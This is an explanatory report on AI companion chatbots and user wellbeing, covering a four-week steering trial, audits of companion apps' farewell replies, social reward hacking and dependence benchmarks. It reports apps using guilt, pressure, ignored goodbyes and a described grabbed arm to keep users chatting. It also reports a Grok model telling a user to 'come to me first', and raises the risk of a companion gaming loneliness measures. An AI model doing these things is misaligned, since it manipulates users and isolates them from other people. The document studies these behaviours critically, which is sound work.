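The researchers set the dial to one of five positions, from −1 to +1, on Meta's Llama 3.1. The dial is more complicated than a written instruction to be warm, but it is harder for users to override. When they simulated users asking for a different style, models with written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point, even at extreme settings.

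The main trial recruited 2,028 UK adults, who talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person a dial setting, a type of topic (emotional and personal matters, or UK policy) and a chatbot with or without memory of earlier chats. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions again about a month later. The table compares participants in the four-week trial whose dial was above zero with those whose dial was below zero.

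| Outcome | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was, first session (0–100) | +11 |
| How engaging the chatbot was, twentieth session (0–100) | +4 |
| How helpful it was, average over the month (0–100) | +0.2 (not statistically significant) |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over (0–100) | +6.0 |
| Feeling understood by it (0–100) | +10.3 |
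| Intention to seek AI companionship in future (0–100) | +5.8 |
| Emotional health | 0.00 SD (not statistically significant) |
| Social health | +0.04 SD (not statistically significant) |

The emotional health score drew mainly on questions about depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, and the social health score on questions about loneliness and social connectedness. The margin of error for social health runs from −0.02 to +0.10 SD, so a sizeable average effect in either direction is unlikely. But the trial did not count hours spent with other people, and any displacement of that time largely cancels out when the groups are compared, as in the comparison of Replika with word games.

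People who discussed emotional matters with a chatbot for a month ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy (−0.06 SD). Compared with people who had only one conversation, the policy group improved and the emotional group did not change. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that emotional conversations may carry an opportunity cost rather than do direct harm. That opportunity cost is relative to another kind of chatbot conversation, not to time with a friend. The evidence for it also comes partly from comparing two studies to which people were not randomly assigned.

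### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish liking something, which is the pleasure it gives, from wanting it, which is the drive to seek it out. The two usually go together, but a gambler, for example, can enjoy betting less each year and still bet more. The trial measured liking by ratings of how likeable and engaging the chatbot was, and wanting by sadness at the end of the week's conversations.

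The relationship-seeking chatbot became 0.17 points less engaging each session, while the relationship-avoiding one became 0.19 points more engaging. Yet people came to want the relationship-seeking chatbot more and the relationship-avoiding one less. Sadness at the end of the week rose in every group, slightly faster among people with the relationship-seeking version. People also felt less understood as the weeks went on.

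This falls well short of showing addiction. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot, and sadness at an ending is normal. In the study, 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, but random variation in their answers would put some of them in that group anyway. The comparison between randomised groups is better evidence. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more showed this pattern. When emotional topics were added to the relationship-seeking chatbot, it was one more for every 11.

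The ratings used to train chatbots usually come from a single session, but the relationship-seeking chatbot's lead in ratings was almost three times as large in the first session as in the twentieth. Collecting ratings later would reduce this error, but the relationship-seeking version would still rate four points higher with no gain in helpfulness or health. Return visits may be a worse guide to wellbeing than ratings, because they partly measure how much users want the chatbot. A company that switched from training on ratings to training on retention could move further from its users' wellbeing.

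People most liked a moderate level of relationship-seeking, a setting of +0.5, and found +1 too much. Developers seem to have been moving towards that level, whether or not they meant to. When the researchers scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025, newer models scored higher on relationship-seeking, and the median 2025 model behaved like a setting of about +0.3.

### How companions reply to a goodbye

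People often say goodbye to a chatbot as they would to a person. At the end of the four-week trial, 44% chose to do so, although it took extra time. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how companion apps respond to a goodbye. In 200 chats on each of six apps, a language model played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply used emotional pressure to keep the user in the chat.

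| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye | Carried advertising |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% | Yes |
| Talkie | 57.0% | Yes |
| Replika | 31.0% | No |
| Character.AI | 26.5% | No |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No |

The average was 37.4% excluding Flourish. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included making the user feel guilty, ignoring the goodbye, and describing the character grabbing the user's arm. Because De Freitas holds shares in the maker of Flourish, somebody independent should repeat the audit, which would be cheap to do.

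The researchers then measured the effect on 1,161 adults, who chatted for 15 minutes, sent a goodbye and received one of six replies. After a friendly, neutral farewell, people stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages. When the chatbot replied that it wanted to say one more thing, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Replies that used guilt, pressure or the grabbed arm kept them for 42 to 63 seconds. Curiosity and anger explained why people stayed, but enjoyment did not. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, and in three quarters of them the person said again that they were leaving.

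An extra 82 seconds is a small opportunity cost. The larger problem is that a company maximising time or messages would keep the tactic. It would count a user who typed "weirdo" as engaged, just like one who was enjoying the chat. Competition may not remove the tactic either. In another experiment, a guilt-inducing farewell made people say they would be more likely to quit the app, but the "one more thing" reply had no more effect on this than a neutral one.

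Longer relationships bring other kinds of pressure. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) describes companions that told users they needed them, or made their love depend on how much the user put into the relationship. Some claimed that only they, and not family or friends, could understand the user. Such claims make the user's other relationships look worse than they are, in addition to delaying a goodbye.

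### When a companion changes what its user wants

Developers could ask users what they want in the long run and train the companion for that, but the companion may already have influenced their answers. In the four-week trial, people with the relationship-seeking chatbot became keener on AI companionship than other participants did, so asking them at the end would give a different result from asking them at the start.

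Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) had identified this problem before the trial, in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*. Alignment research usually treats a person's goals as fixed and asks how to make an AI system pursue them. Socioaffective alignment means fitting the system to human goals while allowing for the ways it and its user change each other. The essay calls a failure of this kind "social reward hacking", in which a system uses social cues to earn short-term rewards, such as longer chats or better ratings, in ways that harm the user's wellbeing. The name comes from a standard worry about AI, illustrated by a cleaning robot that knocks over vases so that it has more to clean up. A companion that left its user needing more company would be a close parallel, and this could happen without its developer intending it.

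The essay sets out three dilemmas: how much comfort now to give up for benefit later, how to keep the user's choices their own, and how to balance AI companionship with human relationships. It offers no way to resolve them, and an engineer couldn't work out what to reward from its definition alone. Its main practical lesson is that the product partly shapes a user's current preferences, so it cannot be judged by those preferences alone.

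A companion that does not simply give adults what they ask for is open to the charge of paternalism, because somebody else has decided what is good for them. Anderson and colleagues answer that users should choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge that does as asked, a collaborator, or a coach that challenges them. The coach would explain its objections briefly, and the user could always overrule it. They admit that defaults and labels would still steer people. A bigger weakness is that the people who would benefit most from the coach may never choose it, since users tend to prefer a sycophantic chatbot.

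Still, a companion tuned to ratings or retention also steers people, usually without telling them. A companion could respect users' choices by asking for their goals before they become attached. Someone might tell a new companion that they want to ring their brother every Sunday, and ask it to hold them to that. They could review the goal after a few days away from the app instead of halfway through a late-night chat. The companion would then enforce the user's own decision, much as the phone limits in the earlier experiment did.

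People also disagree about what wellbeing is. The relationship-seeking chatbot left people in a slightly better mood after each conversation than the relationship-avoiding one did, though the benefit shrank over the month. Someone who thinks wellbeing consists of pleasant experiences should count that in its favour, while someone who cares more about friendship and personal growth will give it little weight. Without settling this disagreement, developers can report mood, loneliness, life satisfaction and human contact separately. They can also start by removing designs that look bad on almost any view, such as farewell messages that keep people in a conversation without making it more enjoyable.

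### Trials with human contact as an outcome

A company could test whether its product displaces time with people by giving a random half of willing new users access straight away and having the rest wait two months. Participants would keep a time diary on a few days, and each could nominate a friend to answer the same questions about how often the two met. For existing users, the company could randomise features such as memory, warmth or unprompted messages. Detecting a difference as small as 0.05 SD would take about 12,600 people, which is roughly the size of the French trial and a tiny fraction of a popular app's users.

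OpenAI has come closest. Its researchers helped run the four-week trial of ChatGPT, and it funded the payments to people who gave up AI for two weeks. Those were research projects, however, not part of its routine safety testing. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* announced that emotional reliance would join the standard tests for new models. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card*, the test checks whether the model's replies break company policy on unhealthy emotional dependence. It cannot show whether users see less of their friends.

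*From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) separates emotional overreliance, which is about how someone uses an AI, from relational harm, which is about the effects of that use. A housebound man who talks to a companion for two hours every night may look overreliant, but if he would otherwise watch television, *V* is low and the companion may be doing him a lot of good. A student with the same habit and friends down the corridor could be losing a great deal, but a test of the companion's replies would score the two conversations alike.

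This also answers the objection that wellbeing-focused design would abandon people who have nobody else. Net benefit is measured against the best alternative the person has, not an ideal friend. But alternatives can improve over months. The housebound man might join a telephone group if someone told him about it. A companion that kept him content without mentioning one would look better in a four-week trial than in a year-long one.

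### Training on what happens later

Long-run outcomes are hard to train on because they come so late. Someone who gets 40 replies a day from a companion receives about 3,600 in three months, and a diary at the end cannot show which replies helped. Researchers call this the credit-assignment problem.

Anderson and colleagues propose three training signals, from cheapest to most expensive. Developers could grade single replies for qualities that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as helping the user see another person's point of view. They could train a second model to predict the outcome from part of a conversation. Or they could survey users weeks later and reward whole conversations that led to less regret or more clarity. The paper's example is a person who keeps asking what a romantic interest's ambiguous signals mean. Replying that the other person is probably busy is kind each time,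 but weeks of such replies can lead the user to put off looking at the situation honestly.

A companion could learn to game any of these signals. If trained to reduce reported loneliness, it might learn to talk its users into giving cheerful answers, which would be another case of social reward hacking. Developers should therefore keep some outcomes out of training and use them only to check the companion's effect on users. Time diaries from a randomised trial would suit this, as would reports from users' friends, whom the companion never talks to.

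Follow-up questions also raise a privacy problem, since few people want a chatbot company to know how often they see their mother. Anderson and colleagues would make such questions voluntary and ask as few as possible. Volunteers may differ from the most attached users, as they did in the deactivation experiments, so the results would have to be interpreted cautiously.

Besides ratings, Anthropic relies heavily on a written standard to train its Claude models. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour the company wants from them. A written standard can rule out conduct that raters enjoy, but it still depends on its authors' judgement about what helps people, which only later outcomes can test.

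### Easy endings and encouragement to see people

When a user says goodbye, a companion should say goodbye back, without asking a new question, hinting at a secret or sending a reproachful message afterwards. The farewell can still be warm. After saying goodbye to the most impersonal chatbot in the four-week trial, 15.8% of people felt worse, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other settings. The neutral farewell in De Freitas's experiment wished people a calm and peaceful day, and most of them left within seconds.

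Winding down a personal conversation may be harder for chatbots than ending one. Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Small Talk*, compared language models with human volunteers who were supporting someone in distress. On several behaviours, the models differed from the humans more consistently when the person stepped back from personal disclosure than when they opened up. Earlier disclosures also tended to affect the models' replies for several turns after the conversation returned to everyday matters. Developers should therefore test what a companion does when its user starts to pull away, as well as when they say goodbye.

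OpenAI already says ChatGPT should guide users to friends, family or a professional when appropriate. Chatbots vary in how well they do this. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) tested four models with 368 messages based on Reddit users' accounts of AI companionship, such as a message calling the chatbot the only one who understands. All four models encouraged companionship more than they set boundaries, and they set weaker boundaries when users seemed more vulnerable. Replies that promoted isolation were rare, which is somewhat reassuring.

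Those models date from 2025, and each test was a single message. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models that were free to consumers in April 2026, in conversations of up to 12 turns. A language model played one of four people, including a recently widowed retiree. In most conversations, that person grew steadily more attached or dependent, or treated the chatbot more and more like a human. A score of 0 means the chatbot kept a boundary, 1 is neutral, and 3 means it actively encouraged the user.

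| Developer | Smaller or older model | Larger or newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.14 (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 0.26 (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |
| OpenAI | 0.39 (GPT-5-nano) | 0.40 (GPT-5) |
| Google | 0.80 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 0.82 (Gemini 3 Flash) |
| xAI | 0.99 (Grok Fast) | 0.82 (Grok 4.1 Fast) |

These averages include ordinary conversations in which the user did not become attached. When the user escalated in every way at once, the Grok models and Gemini 3 Flash passed 1.5 by the twelfth turn, while both Claude models stayed below 0.5. One Grok model came close to instructing a user to divert contact from other people to itself, saying "come to me first" because it was always there and needed no appointment.

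Models from the same company scored similarly regardless of size. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that training choices matter most, which would mean that companies can change the behaviour if they want to. The main judge and the simulated user were both Claude models, which might have favoured Anthropic, but a judge from OpenAI ranked the eight models in almost the same order.

A low score shows that a chatbot avoids encouraging attachment, but it doesn't show that its users have fuller lives. In the four-week trial, the relationship-avoiding chatbot didn't improve people's social health compared with the relationship-seeking one. A chatbot can also be warm without being useful. *CompanionBench* (2026) found that leading models fell short mainly on the substance of their support, and that models built for role-play ranked near the bottom.

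Encouraging users to talk to loved ones at the end of every reply costs a company nothing and probably changes little. Helping someone word a message to a sister they haven't spoken to since Christmas is more likely to lead to a call. For a user with no sister to write to, the companion might help find a choir that takes beginners. The fair test of either kind of help is whether the user made contact with someone, which again requires asking them later.

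### Published results, and who pays

OpenAI added emotional reliance to its pre-release safety review with GPT-5.1, in November 2025. Anthropic publishes evaluations of how Claude handles conversations about suicide and self-harm. It also publishes evaluations of sycophancy, which matters here because a flattering chatbot may make users find their friends less satisfying. For Replika and Character.AI, the most useful figures come from De Freitas's outside audit.

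Outsiders can learn little from a single pass rate. The two judges in the *CoMPASS* tests graded the same conversations but disagreed on 10 of the 24 main comparisons about whether the chatbot clearly became more encouraging under pressure. Companies should therefore publish the conversations and grading instructions as well as the score. They should also repeat the tests after every major update. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) replaced the default model for everyday chats in August, so a year-long study that began the previous autumn would have covered several versions. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) offers a shared set of tests that check, among other things, whether a chatbot undermines the user's other relationships or asks the user to come back, with separate results for adults and teenagers.

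The strongest commercial objection is that companies earn more when people use their products more. Advertising ties income directly to time, and two of the three apps with advertising used manipulative farewells the most. But Chai also carried advertising and used them the least of the five apps that did, so the business model alone doesn't determine how often an app uses them. A subscriber who uses an app for ten minutes a day pays the same as one who uses it for two hours, and costs less to serve. But a subscription company still needs renewals, and people can renew because they want to keep using an app, even if they don't like using it.

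Customers who buy companions for other people could change those incentives. A university that buys one for its students, or a health service that offers one to widowed patients, wants to improve their lives and has no interest in longer chats. Such a buyer could refuse to sign a contract until the company produced a randomised trial that measured users' contact with other people, and could make renewal depend on a further trial.
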